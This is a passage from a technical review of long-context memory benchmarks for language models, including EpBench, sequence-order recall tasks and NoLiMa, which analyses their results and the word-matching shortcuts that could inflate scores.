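| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.06 |

All four models did better on the sorted book when two events matched, but none of the overall differences was statistically significant. The test treated the two sets of scores as independent samples, although each model answered the same questions about both books. A paired test, which compares the two answers to each question, would have been more likely to detect a small effect.

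The comparison seems to leave out the questions that shuffling should affect most, the 90 about the latest event and the order of events. The published counts add up to 366, which is the number of simple recall questions for the short book. A model that relies on the last mention of a character should do much better on those 90 questions when the chapters are in date order. Huet and colleagues also released a sorted version of the long book, where this would be easier to measure, but they reported no scores for it.

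### Which passage came first?

Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested order of appearance directly in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, adapting a method that psychologists use on people and animals. In the Sequence Order Recall Task, a model gets two short passages from a book and has to pick the one that came first. The answer is A or B, so guessing is right half the time, and no judge is needed.

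The dataset has about 36,000 pairs of passages from nine books, including novels, a physics text and a long essay. The passages are 20 or 50 words long. All nine books had recently entered the public domain in the United States, which made it less likely that the models had trained on them.

This task is almost the reverse of an EpBench question. The passages appear word for word in the text, so a model can find them by literal matching, and the hard part is knowing where they were.

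The researchers first asked the questions without giving the models any of the book. A reader can sometimes guess the order of two passages from their content alone, for example when one introduces a character. But the models scored between 49% and 57%, so the task depends on access to the text.

Most models did well when the prompt included an excerpt containing both passages. In the main test, which used excerpts of 250 to 2,500 words, nine of the ten models scored between 77% and 95%. With excerpts of 10,000 and 20,000 words, the best model, Mixtral-8x22B, fell from 95% to 79%. Another version of Mixtral fell from 89% to 56%, although the excerpts still fitted in its context window.

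The other two ways of giving a model the book worked badly. Fine-tuning two models on the books did not substantially improve them. With RAG, accuracy was between 55% and 67%, partly because the search program returned passages in order of similarity to the question, not in their order in the book. When the search found the right passages and the researchers restored the book's order, Llama 3 8B scored around 90%.

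Pink and colleagues also tested 155 people, recruited from the reading site Goodreads, who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days. From memory, they correctly put in order 64% of the pairs of 50-word passages and 56% of the pairs of 20-word passages. Their accuracy rose to 76% for 50-word passages more than 25,000 words apart. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' 95%, because the people were remembering a whole novel about a week later, while the models had a short excerpt in their context.

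A follow-up, *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory* (Pink, Saxena and Toneva, 2025), found that Llama 3.1 8B performed about as well as the human readers when given the whole novel. It also tested EM-LLM, a modification that has the same model read through a 4,096-token window and retrieve stored episodes from earlier in the text. This version could order passages when enough of the excerpt was inside its window, but over the whole book it did no better than chance, even when it retrieved the right episodes. Pink and colleagues think the stored episodes lacked information about when they occurred.

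### A timeline inside the model

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism that unmodified 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 use to work out where a passage falls in a text. They gave each model the full novel, about 93,000 tokens, after removing chapter numbers and dates. They then asked about 296 pairs of 50-word passages that 97 of the human readers had also judged.

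Human readers and the models were close to chance for passages near each other and more accurate for passages far apart, where both models reached at least 70%. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the readers' at any distance, but the larger model was more accurate than the readers for passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. These results compare average accuracy, so the models may well have failed on different pairs from the readers.

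A novel's plot gives clues to its order, so the researchers also cut the book into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. They made four scrambled versions and tested 600 pairs from each. Accuracy hardly changed, and none of the differences was significant, so the models didn't need the plot. They also probably didn't rely on having seen the novel in training, since that would not help with the order of a scrambled copy.

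The researchers then looked for where the models kept this information. These models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head stores a list of numbers for every token, and at each later token it outputs a weighted average of the stored lists. The researchers looked for directions in these numbers along which passages line up in the order of the text. They fitted the directions on 60,000 random nouns so that the meaning of the text would not influence them, then checked them on the scrambled novels and a transcript from the British Parliament.

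One attention head stood out in each model. When the question repeats a passage, this head attends strongly to where the passage first occurred (64% of its attention in the smaller model and 39% in the larger one) and retrieves a value that reflects the passage's position. The model can then compare the values for the two passages.

To test whether the models use this value, Pink and colleagues changed it while the models read the two passages in the question. If o is the head's output and w is the timeline direction, with length 1, the altered output is

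o′ = o + (α − 1)⟨o, w⟩w

where ⟨o, w⟩ is the position value. Setting α to 0 removes the timeline and leaves the rest of the output alone. This lowered accuracy by 10–15% in both models, to near chance. In the smaller model, the researchers tried the same removal on every head, and only this one proved necessary for high accuracy. Strengthening the timeline with α = 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%. Together these results are good evidence that the timeline causes the correct answers and doesn't merely accompany them.

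Smaller experiments suggest that the mechanism also exists in models other than Llama. On texts of 8,000 tokens, disabling the corresponding head reduced accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral 7B and from 65% to 60% in Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B to order four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, a task closer to EpBench's lists. Its average tau was 0.63 in a 500-word excerpt and 0.31 in a 25,000-word one. Disabling the head reduced these to 0.54 and 0.11, so the model seems to have other ways to order passages in a short text but to rely mostly on this head in a long one.

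The timeline records position in the text, but EpBench's latest-event questions depend on dates. A model that used the timeline to find a character's latest event would pick the last one mentioned, which in the shuffled book is often an earlier event. Pink and colleagues removed the dates from their novel and never asked about calendar order, so their results don't show whether models rely on text position when a question requires comparing dates. Asking EpBench's latest-event questions about the shuffled and sorted books, with this head on and off, would test this directly.

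## Which shortcuts could pass for recall, and does the generated story block them?

A model could answer some EpBench questions correctly without recalling the events. It could match words, copy a nearby detail, notice a passage that stands out, stop at the first match, rely on a familiar name or repeat something from its training data. Huet and colleagues designed the book to make most of these shortcuts harder. Shortcuts can inflate scores, so they can't explain why models miss many of the scattered events, but the gaps in the design matter more as models improve.

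### Matching words

EpBench does little to prevent literal matching. Each chapter must contain its date, place and character's full name word for word, and the questions repeat them in the same form. Of the 36 question templates, 22 use only these details as cues, and they supply 442 of the 686 questions about the long book. For all 442, a word search finds every matching chapter. The other 14 templates include the type of event, such as "Parkour Workshop", which a chapter can describe without naming.

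Combining cues makes the search hardly more difficult. A program can search for "Jackson Ramos" and "Central Park" separately and keep the chapters that contain both. Since each chapter covers one event, details recorded in the same chapter belong to the same event.

The answer may be several paragraphs away from the cue, so a model can't always find it by copying whatever follows the matching words, as it can on the passkey test. But a program that searches chapter by chapter could still answer questions that ask for dates. Each chapter should contain only one date, always in the same format, so the program can find the chapters with "Jackson Ramos" and copy the date from each. This should work for 113 of the 686 questions, including those about the latest date and the order of dates. With the whole book in context, GPT-4o averaged 0.80 on dates when the cue was a place, 0.75 when it was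 a character and only 0.52 when it was both.

Protagonists are harder to pick out because each chapter also names minor characters. But the generator uses each minor character's name in only one chapter, while 25 of the 34 main characters appear in at least two. So a full name that appears in more than one chapter must belong to a main character, and this rule identifies the protagonist in 187 of the 196 chapters. These estimates assume that no chapter mentions another event's date, place or character in passing. The writing prompt forbids other dates and places, but the exact checks don't test for them.

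Literal matching could explain GPT-4o's 0.96 on questions where a single detail fits only one event. But GPT-4o scored much lower on common cues, where a perfect word search would have found every matching chapter, so it clearly doesn't search that reliably. A future model that scored close to 1 on these questions might only have become better at searching.

### An answer beside the cue

In a needle test, the answer is usually in the same sentence as the words that the question repeats. To avoid this, the EpBench generator assigns each detail to a random paragraph. In a chapter of n paragraphs, two given details share a paragraph with probability 1/n. The long book has 17 chapters of one paragraph, 27 of two, 16 of three and so on up to 25 of ten, so the expected number of chapters in which the two details share a paragraph is

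17/1 + 27/2 + 16/3 + … + 25/10 ≈ 57

which gives the 29% mentioned earlier. The 17 one-paragraph chapters have no protection at all, but they make up less than a third of this total.

In each of the book's first four chapters, the place and the character's name are in the same paragraph. In chapter 1, they are both in the sentence about Edwards's cat leaps. The date is in a different paragraph from the name in every one of these chapters except chapter 3, about Henry Reed's photography exhibition in Port Jefferson, whose single paragraph contains all four details. A question about where Edwards was is therefore easier to answer from nearby words than one about when he was there.

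Reading only the paragraphs that contain the cue is less likely to work when a question has several matching events. The chance that every matching chapter has the answer in the same paragraph as the cue is about 8% for two events (0.29²) and 0.2% for five.

Even when the details are in different paragraphs, they are close together. The average chapter is about 525 tokens long, so a model that has found the right chapter only has to connect details within a small part of the book. The long-range part of the task is finding every matching chapter among 196.

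### A passage that stands out

Every chapter of the EpBench book contains an event, and the same model writes them all from the same prompt, so the book has no contrast like the one between a needle about sandwiches and an essay about programming. The styles vary, from 16 comedies to 36 tragedies, but no question mentions a style, so noticing a horror chapter among romances doesn't help a model tell whether that chapter answers the question.

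Odd events could still stand out. In the realism comparison, GPT-4o did better on them than on realistic events when one event matched. The gap was 0.06 with two matching events (0.61 against 0.55) and 0.07 with three to five (0.68 against 0.61), neither larger than one standard error. Oddness may help a model find a single event, but there is little evidence that it helps with recalling several scattered events.

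The full name also stands out somewhat within each chapter, because it appears in one paragraph of a text that otherwise mostly uses "he" or "she". Huet and colleagues found that the writing model strongly tends to put the name near the start of that paragraph. This makes the sentence about Edwards's cat leaps read a little like a needle. But every chapter has a similar sentence, so a model can't pick out the right one by form alone.

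### Stopping at the first match

The skewed draws provide plenty of questions on which a model can't give a full answer if it stops at the first matching event. How much it loses by stopping depends on the score, however. If it names one of n correct items and nothing else, its score is

F1 = 2/(n + 1)

The table compares this with two actual results on the long book. It assumes that each matching event contributes a different item to the answer.

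| Matching events | F1 for naming only one | GPT-4o, whole book in context | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 3–5 | 0.33–0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 6–17 | 0.11–0.29 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

When two events match a question, a model that always found one and stopped would get a higher F1 than GPT-4o did, so F1 on these questions is a poor test of whether a model looks for a second event. F1 is a much better test when six or more events match. GPT-4o scored 0.53 on those questions, far above what it could get by naming one event each time.

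The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini probably took this shortcut. On the short book, where no cue matches more than three events, naming only one event would score 0.67 when two match and 0.50 when three match. The fine-tuned model scored 0.62 and 0.46, compared with about 1.00 on questions about one event. All its training examples concerned single events, so it wasn't trained to name more than one. Its lower scores on the long book would be consistent with the same shortcut if it also got that one event wrong more often.

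### Recognising familiar names

A model might answer whenever the words in a question look familiar, without checking that they belong to the same event. EpBench tests for this with absent-event questions. A program takes an event in the book and replaces each of its four details with probability one half. The replacements come from other chapters for inner questions, and from dates, places, names and event types that the book never uses for outer questions. The program then inserts the altered event into the usual templates and keeps only the questions that no event in the book matches.

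Huet and colleagues illustrate both kinds with the parkour workshop in chapter 1 and the template for questions about who took part in a given type of event at a given place.

For the inner question, the program replaces the date with May 7, 2024 and the place with Central Park. This template doesn't use the date, so the question becomes who took part in parkour workshops at Central Park. Parkour workshops and Central Park are both in the book, but never in the same event. To answer correctly that nobody did, a model has to match events to their locations, so the question tests binding.

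For the outer question, the program replaces only the type of event, so the question becomes who took part in laser tag tournaments at Bethpage Black Course. There are no laser tag tournaments anywhere in the book, so a model can answer correctly just by recognising that the event type is unfamiliar, even if it doesn't know what happened at the golf course.

An inner question needs at least two details in its cue, because a single detail from another chapter would match that chapter's event and the program would discard the question. All 60 simple recall questions with a single-detail cue and no matching event are therefore outer questions. Huet and colleagues don't report how many of the other 90 are inner. A model that answered only when every detail in the cue appeared somewhere in the book would get every outer question right and every inner one wrong. It would score at least 0.40 (60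 of 150) on absent events without binding any details together.

GPT-4o answered 24 of these 150 questions incorrectly when it had the whole long book in context. Huet and colleagues read all 24 and found that 17 were inner questions and 7 were outer. At most 90 of the 150 questions are inner and at least 60 are outer, so GPT-4o's error rate was at least 19% on inner questions and at most 12% on outer ones. It therefore had more trouble with binding than with recognising unfamiliar details. The table combines their description of the errors with GPT-4o's scores for each kind of cue.

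| Details in the cue | Questions | Inner errors | Outer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 | – | 3 |
| Place, character or content alone | 45 | – | 0 |
| Date and character | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Date and content | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Date and place | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Place and character | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Place and content | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Character and content | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Date, character and content | 5 | 3 | 0 |
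| Place, character and content | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Date, place and character | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Date, place and content | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 150 | 17 | 7 |

Of the 17 inner errors, 14 involve a character. We would expect about 10 by chance, because 55 of the 90 combined cues include a character, so this is only weak evidence of a particular weakness with names.

The outer errors all involve a date. Three are about August 24, 2024, which isn't in the book. Asked what happened that day, where and to whom, GPT-4o gave three event types, three places and four names, all taken from chapters about other dates. Huet and colleagues traced part of this to GPT-4o merging two chapters. One describes a storytelling festival at the American Museum of Natural History on December 25, 2025, and the other a murder mystery dinner at One World Trade Center on November 13, 2026. Confusing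 the year wouldn't explain the answer, because neither event is among those the book places on August 24, 2026.

Two more outer errors concern April 9, 2026, a date on which the book has 12 events. Asked where that day's charity gala took place, GPT-4o named the High Line and Lincoln Center, the same places it gave for the chess championship. The book has no charity gala. The only event at the High Line that day was an astronomy night, and nothing happened at Lincoln Center. GPT-4o seems to have looked for places connected with the date and ignored the event type, and it still got one place wrong.

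The remaining two errors are about Zoe Rivera. The book has a Zoe Brown, but GPT-4o didn't confuse the two, because the chapters behind its answers contain no one with the first name Zoe or the last name Rivera.

A word search would have avoided the errors about August 24, 2024, Zoe Rivera and the chess championship, since none of these terms is in the book. It could also answer many inner questions by checking whether any chapter contains all the details. The absent-event questions therefore guard well against answers based on vague familiarity, but less well against systematic literal matching.

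Some inner questions could also have a debatable answer, because the program treats two event types as different whenever their names differ. If a question asked about an art exhibition opening at a place that had only a photography exhibition, the recorded answer would be that there was no such event, but a sensible reader might count the photography exhibition as one.

### Knowledge from training

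EpBench uses a new story, so it avoids the leakage that affects tests on published novels. A model could not have learned from earlier text that Edwards went to a parkour workshop at Bethpage Black Course.

General knowledge could still help a model guess, because the New York places are real. It might guess, for example, that a museum hosted an exhibition or a lecture. This probably adds little, since GPT-4o's scores on the science-fiction book, where the places are invented, were close to its New York scores when two or more events matched.

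Huet and colleagues call the benchmark "contamination-free by design", meaning that test material can't have leaked into a model's training data. This was fair for their own in-context and RAG tests, which used models released before the book. But they published the book, the questions and the answers in January 2025. *LMEB* links to a copy on the data repository Figshare, and its own version is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. That version contains 3,644 questions and 2,838 event texts from several of the books, with labels showing which texts are relevant to which questions. Any model trained after January 2025 may have seen the material, so a high score from a model of late 2026 would need a contamination check.

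The fine-tuning experiment suggests what leaked answers could do. GPT-4o-mini was trained 30 times over on 3,199 questions, which included every test question about a single event. Without the book in its prompt, it then scored slightly higher than GPT-4o with the book on simple recall questions about one event, but far lower on all the others. A leak limited to single-event questions would therefore leave a recognisable pattern. A leak of the full answer key might not, because it would also include the answers with longer lists and those about absent events.

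A brief exposure may have much less effect. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, challenge the assumption that a small amount of contamination invalidates a benchmark's results. They varied model size, the amount of training data and how many times the model saw each test example, up to 144. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so we can't infer from their results how much a current model would remember of EpBench.

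If the book leaks into training data, the best remedy is to generate another. Changing the generator's seed produces different events and therefore different answers. Rewording an EpBench question would leave its answer unchanged, so a model that had memorised the facts could still benefit. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues examine repairs to leaked benchmarks that modify the original questions or add new ones based on them, and note that researchers had proposed many such repairs without rigorously testing them.

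Writing a new book also takes few tokens compared with testing a model on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 371 drafts to get the long book's 196 accepted chapters, and 287 of those drafts reached the true-or-false check. At about 525 tokens per draft, the writing came to roughly 195,000 tokens, less than twice the length of the finished book. Answering all 686 questions with the book in context requires processing the book 686 times.

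Huet and colleagues suggest also using their generator to produce training tasks. A model trained on many such books could learn that each chapter has one date, that minor characters never return, and that a date and a place together fit at most one event. These regularities would help it with any new book from the same generator, even if the events were new. To guard against this, the new book would also need different rules, such as chapters with several dates or minor characters who reappear.

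### Controls that would measure the gaps

Each of these shortcuts could be measured directly. The last column of the table covers the experiments that Huet and colleagues report.

| Control | Shortcut it would measure | Run on EpBench? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the questions without the book | Knowledge from training, guessing | No |
| Answer with keyword search alone | Literal matching | No |
| Replace names and dates with descriptions | Literal matching | No |
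| Score one-paragraph chapters separately | An answer beside the cue | No |
| Compare odd events with realistic ones | A passage that stands out | Yes, for six models |
| Score inner and outer questions separately | Recognising familiar names | Only a count of GPT-4o's errors |

The simplest control is to ask the questions without the book, and other researchers do this routinely. Pink and colleagues did it for their test of passage order. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026), a study of memory systems, uses one model to answer every question in a benchmark and includes a run in which that model receives no memories. The EpBench fine-tuning experiment already used a prompt without the book, so the only missing step is to give the same prompt to the original GPT-4o-mini. The results should be reported separately for each number of matching events, because a model that sensibly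 refuses every question gets full marks on the questions with no matching event.

**Keyword search.** The usual baseline is BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a question and gives rare words more weight. In the version used by *RealCompanion* (2026), a test based on people's long-term conversations, a word that occurs in d of N texts has the weight

ln[1 + (N − d + 0.5)/(d + 0.5)]

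Across EpBench's 196 chapters, a word found in one chapter would have a weight of 4.9, a word found in 15 chapters 2.5, and a word found in every chapter almost 0. A rare surname would therefore dominate the ranking.

The standard settings would need changes for EpBench. *RealCompanion* splits questions into single words and drops those shorter than three characters. This would remove the "13" from "September 13, 2025", so the search could not tell that date from others in the same month. Splitting names would also mix up Jackson Ramos and Sofia Ramos. A fair baseline should search for whole dates, places and names, and return every chapter that contains them all.

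*RealCompanion* also includes baselines that ignore the question's content. One returns 20 random messages and another returns the 20 most recent. On EpBench, giving a model random chapters would show how many points it can earn by guessing from names and places that recur throughout the book.

Questions could describe dates and characters instead of naming them, so that their wording no longer matches the chapter's. For example, "September 13, 2025" could become "the day after September 12, 2025". Characters are harder to describe, because the writing prompt tells the model to leave out their backgrounds. The question would have to identify Edwards by something he did, such as demonstrating cat leaps at a golf course, and then ask about his other events. A lower score could then come either from the lack of matching words or from the extra step of identifying him. To separate the two, researchers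 could ask the same two-step question with and without shared words. Other tests have removed word overlap from their questions, but their texts and tasks differ from EpBench's.

The control using one-paragraph chapters requires no new answers from any model, since the record includes each chapter's length, but the sample is small. If questions are spread evenly over the chapters, only about 13 of the 150 simple questions about one event concern a one-paragraph chapter. With GPT-4o's standard deviation of 0.38, their average score would have a standard error of about 0.11, so only a large difference would be detectable. The full set of 3,199 questions about single events should contain about 280 on these chapters, enough for a much more precise comparison. Grouping all chapters by whether the cue and the answer share a paragraph would be better still, because most of the unprotected cases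 are in longer chapters.

*MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants, includes another useful control. Alongside its keyword search, it tests the model with only the conversations that contain the evidence. EpBench could similarly give a model only the matching chapters. Any remaining errors would come from reading those chapters or from scoring the answer, and the difference from the normal score would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the chapters.

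## What happens to scores when other tests remove word matching?

EpBench's questions usually repeat a date, place or name exactly as it appears in the book, so a high score may depend on those shared words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence with questions that share almost no words with the sentence that answers them. In texts of 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models tested scored less than half what they had scored on short texts.

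### NoLiMa: a needle without matching words

NoLiMa keeps the form of the original needle test. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer "Yuki", a model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, which adds a second step of general knowledge. The researchers call these steps hops. Other needles rely on common sense, such as one about a vegan character that is paired with a question about who cannot eat fish.

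Modarressi and colleagues compared NoLiMa with older tests by calculating what share of the words in a question also appear in the text that answers it. The share was about 91% for the original needle test, 57% for RULER's single-needle task and 7% for NoLiMa.

They built the haystacks from short snippets of ten books, so that a model couldn't rely on remembering a whole book. They then removed sentences with words too similar to the questions' keywords, and had Llama 3.3 70B flag any passage that might answer a question by accident. They tested each model 7,540 times at each length, once for every combination of 58 question-needle pairs, 26 needle positions and five haystacks.

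The table gives accuracy in percent. The base score uses each question's best result from texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. This makes it a generous baseline, especially for weaker models. For example, GPT-4o-mini has a base score of 84.9% but scored 67.7% at 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
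| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.7 | 74.5 | 60.1 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.9 | 44.1 | 32.6 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o did better on EpBench, even though the text was three times as long. It scored 0.96 on the 100,000-token book when the question gave a single detail that fitted one event. The two tests differ in many ways, but we would expect this gap if GPT-4o relied heavily on matching words to answer EpBench's easiest questions.

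The strongest models have since overcome most of this difficulty. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for four of NoLiMa's needles in texts of up to a million characters, or roughly 240,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of two-hop questions that models answered correctly.

| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 1 million characters |
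|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 81 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 50 | 25 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also answered every one-hop question correctly at a million characters. Each score covers only 16 questions, so one error would lower it by about six points, and all four needles are about diet. Still, GPT-5 was more than a year old when these results appeared, and it shows no sign of the collapse that NoLiMa found in 2024 models.

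Small models still struggle. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. The model's score on QA-1, an ordinary question-answering task, fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

### Failing to find or failing to infer?

When a model misses Yuki in a long text, it may have failed to find the needle, or found it but failed to connect the opera house with Dresden. The high base scores show that most models can make the connection in a short text, but it may be harder to make in a long one.

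Modarressi and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B by putting matching words back into the questions. In the direct version, the question mentions the opera house. In the multiple-choice version, the question is still about Dresden or Saxony, but it lists four characters from the text, one of whom is the right answer.

| Text length | Direct | One hop | One hop, with four names | Two hops | Two hops, with four names |
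|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 98.3 | 84.1 | 98.7 | 57.4 | 96.3 |
| 16,000 tokens | 98.5 | 73.2 | 97.4 | 42.7 | 94.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 98.5 | 56.2 | 93.1 | 25.9 | 87.2 |

The direct version can't separate the two explanations, because it removes the inference along with the search. The multiple-choice version is more informative, because the model still has to connect Saxony with the opera house. Guessing explains little of the improvement. If a model knows the answer with probability p and otherwise picks a name at random, its score is

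p + (1 − p)/4

so a score of 87.2% corresponds to p ≈ 0.83, about three times the 25.9% it scored without the names.

With four names to look up, the model no longer has to search the whole text for something related to Saxony. Most of the fall in scores therefore seems to come from the difficulty of finding the needle. The names may also help because the needle is the only sentence of its kind in a mixture of book snippets, so a model that looks up all four characters might simply choose the one whose sentence seems out of place.

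However, finding the needle and making the inference aren't entirely separate steps. If the model found the needle first and then made the inference with a fixed chance of success, the two-hop score would be a constant fraction of the one-hop score. For Llama 3.3 70B, that fraction fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 68% at 8,000, 58% at 16,000 and 46% at 32,000. This is probably because the model needs the inference to find the needle, since it can't recognize Yuki's sentence as relevant until it connects Saxony with the opera house.

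The distance between the needle and the question isn't the main cause either. In another experiment, Modarressi and colleagues kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and added more text before it, so the distance stayed the same. Accuracy on two-hop questions still fell as the text grew. They conclude that the amount of competing text overloads the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the others.

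Step-by-step reasoning helped, but accuracy at 32,000 tokens stayed low. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason before answering raised its two-hop accuracy at that length from 25.9% to 34.3%. On the ten hardest question-needle pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. The question offers only one clue, so the model has little to break into smaller steps.

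*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes accuracy falling with length even when retrieval succeeds completely. A better control would mark the needle and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If accuracy returned to the short-text level, the model had been failing to find the needle, but if it stayed lower, length was interfering with the inference itself. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* includes such a condition, in which the researchers mark the evidence by hand.

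The paper's own method, which uses the question to adjust how the model encodes token positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. Adjusting positions shouldn't teach the model facts such as where an opera house is, so it probably already had the knowledge it needed for many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

### Misleading matches and small needles

Matching words can also mislead models. When Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, such as "Dresden", the models did much worse. The researchers define a model's effective length as the longest text on which it keeps at least 85% of its base score. With the extra sentence, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Its base score also fell, from 99.3% to 93.8%, so the sentence did some harm even in short texts.

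Hong and colleagues tested a related kind of distraction in *Context Rot* by adding sentences that were on the same topic as the needle but didn't answer the question. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Chroma, which published the report, sells search software and so has a commercial interest in showing the weaknesses of long prompts, but NoLiMa's results are consistent with the report's findings.

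EpBench's book is full of such distractions, since many of its events match part of a combined cue. NoLiMa removes most of the competing sentences from its haystacks, so its standard scores probably understate how hard an indirect question would be in a book like EpBench's.

The size of the needle also affects scores. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on biomedical questions, general knowledge and mathematics. For each question, they prepared a small, a medium and a large passage, all containing the answer. For a question about the location of a genetic variant, the small passage is a single sentence stating the location, the medium one adds the database query that produced the answer, and the large one also adds the rows that the query returned. They placed the passage among documents on related topics that didn't contain the answer, about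 20,000 tokens in all.

| Model, biomedical questions | Small passage | Large passage | Large passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 73% | 96% |

These models also scored 96–98% on the small passage without the other documents. They could read the sentence and answer from it, so the low scores in the second column come from the surrounding text rather than from a harder inference.

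Position also affected scores more when the passage was small. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% when the small passage came first and 33% when it was near the end. With the large passage, its score fell from 84% to 65%.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a larger passage attracts more attention because it contains more relevant words. But in the biomedical example, the large passage also repeats the answer in the database rows, so size and repetition change together. The researchers could separate the two effects by lengthening the small passage with relevant text that doesn't repeat the answer.

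In EpBench, a full date is a small needle and the event type is more like a large one, which is consistent with the somewhat higher scores for content cues.

### When the answer comes before the cue

In the original needle test, the answer follows the words that the question repeats. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (An, Ma et al., 2024) argues that this makes the task too easy, because language models readily learn to find a repeated phrase and copy what came next. The paper's test, VAL Probing, includes cases where the answer comes before those words.

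It has three tasks, each with about 3,000 examples and texts of about 32,000 tokens:

- In the database task, the question gives an item's ID, and the model has to return the label or description that follows it.
- In the code task, the question gives a line from a Python function, and the model has to return the function's name, which comes before that line.
- In the document task, the question gives a fragment of a sentence, and the model has to return the words on both sides.

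The next table gives average scores in percent. The document scores are calculated from each model's overall average and its scores on the other two tasks.

| Model | Database (answer follows) | Document (both sides) | Code (answer precedes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.6 | 81.3 | 66.1 |
| LongAlign-13B | 82.9 | 71.8 | 50.8 |
| InternLM2-20B | 74.9 | 66.3 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 47.5 | 74.1 | 20.3 |
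| FILM-7B | 89.0 | 85.4 | 83.3 |

All five models did worst when the answer came before the cue. But the order may not be the reason, because the tasks also use different kinds of text and different scoring. The document task gives partial credit for each correct word, while the code task requires the exact name. These differences could matter a lot, since Mistral did far better on documents than on the database, even though the database answers simply follow the ID. A fair test would change the order but keep the text and scoring the same.

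NoLiMa comes closer to this, because it has two versions of each needle. "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" puts the answer before the clue, and the inverted version puts it after. Models did worse when the answer came second, which is the opposite of VAL Probing's result.

Modarressi and colleagues suggest that the order matters because a model reads from left to right. In the first version, it has already read "Yuki" when it reaches the opera house, so it can store the name together with the place. In the inverted version, the name comes after the place, so the model can't do this. If they are right, an answer that follows the cue is easy to copy when the question repeats the cue word for word, but harder to find when the model has to recognise the cue by association.

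Further training also largely removed the weakness seen in VAL Probing. An and colleagues trained Mistral-7B v0.2 on questions whose answers lay at random positions in long texts. The resulting model, FILM-7B, scored 83.3% on the code task, up from 20.3%. Low scores of this kind may therefore reflect a model's training more than a limit of its design.

Every VAL Probing question quotes the text exactly, so a model can still use word matching. The test measures whether the model can find an answer that comes before or after the quoted words. EpBench requires this too, because the answer can be on either side of the cue within a chapter.

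### Choosing among identical requests

A test can also keep the matching words but make them useless for choosing an answer. *Michelangelo* (Vodrahalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed latent structure queries, in which the model has to build up a structure from pieces spread through the text and then answer a question about it. In one task, the text contains a long series of operations on a Python list, and no single passage contains the answer to the question about the list's final state.

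Another of their tasks, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), uses a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. OpenAI later released its own version, in which two, four or eight of the requests are identical. If the user asks several times for a poem about tapirs, the model might be asked at the end to return the second one. A word search would find every request for such a poem but wouldn't identify the second, so the model has to track their order and then reproduce the right poem.

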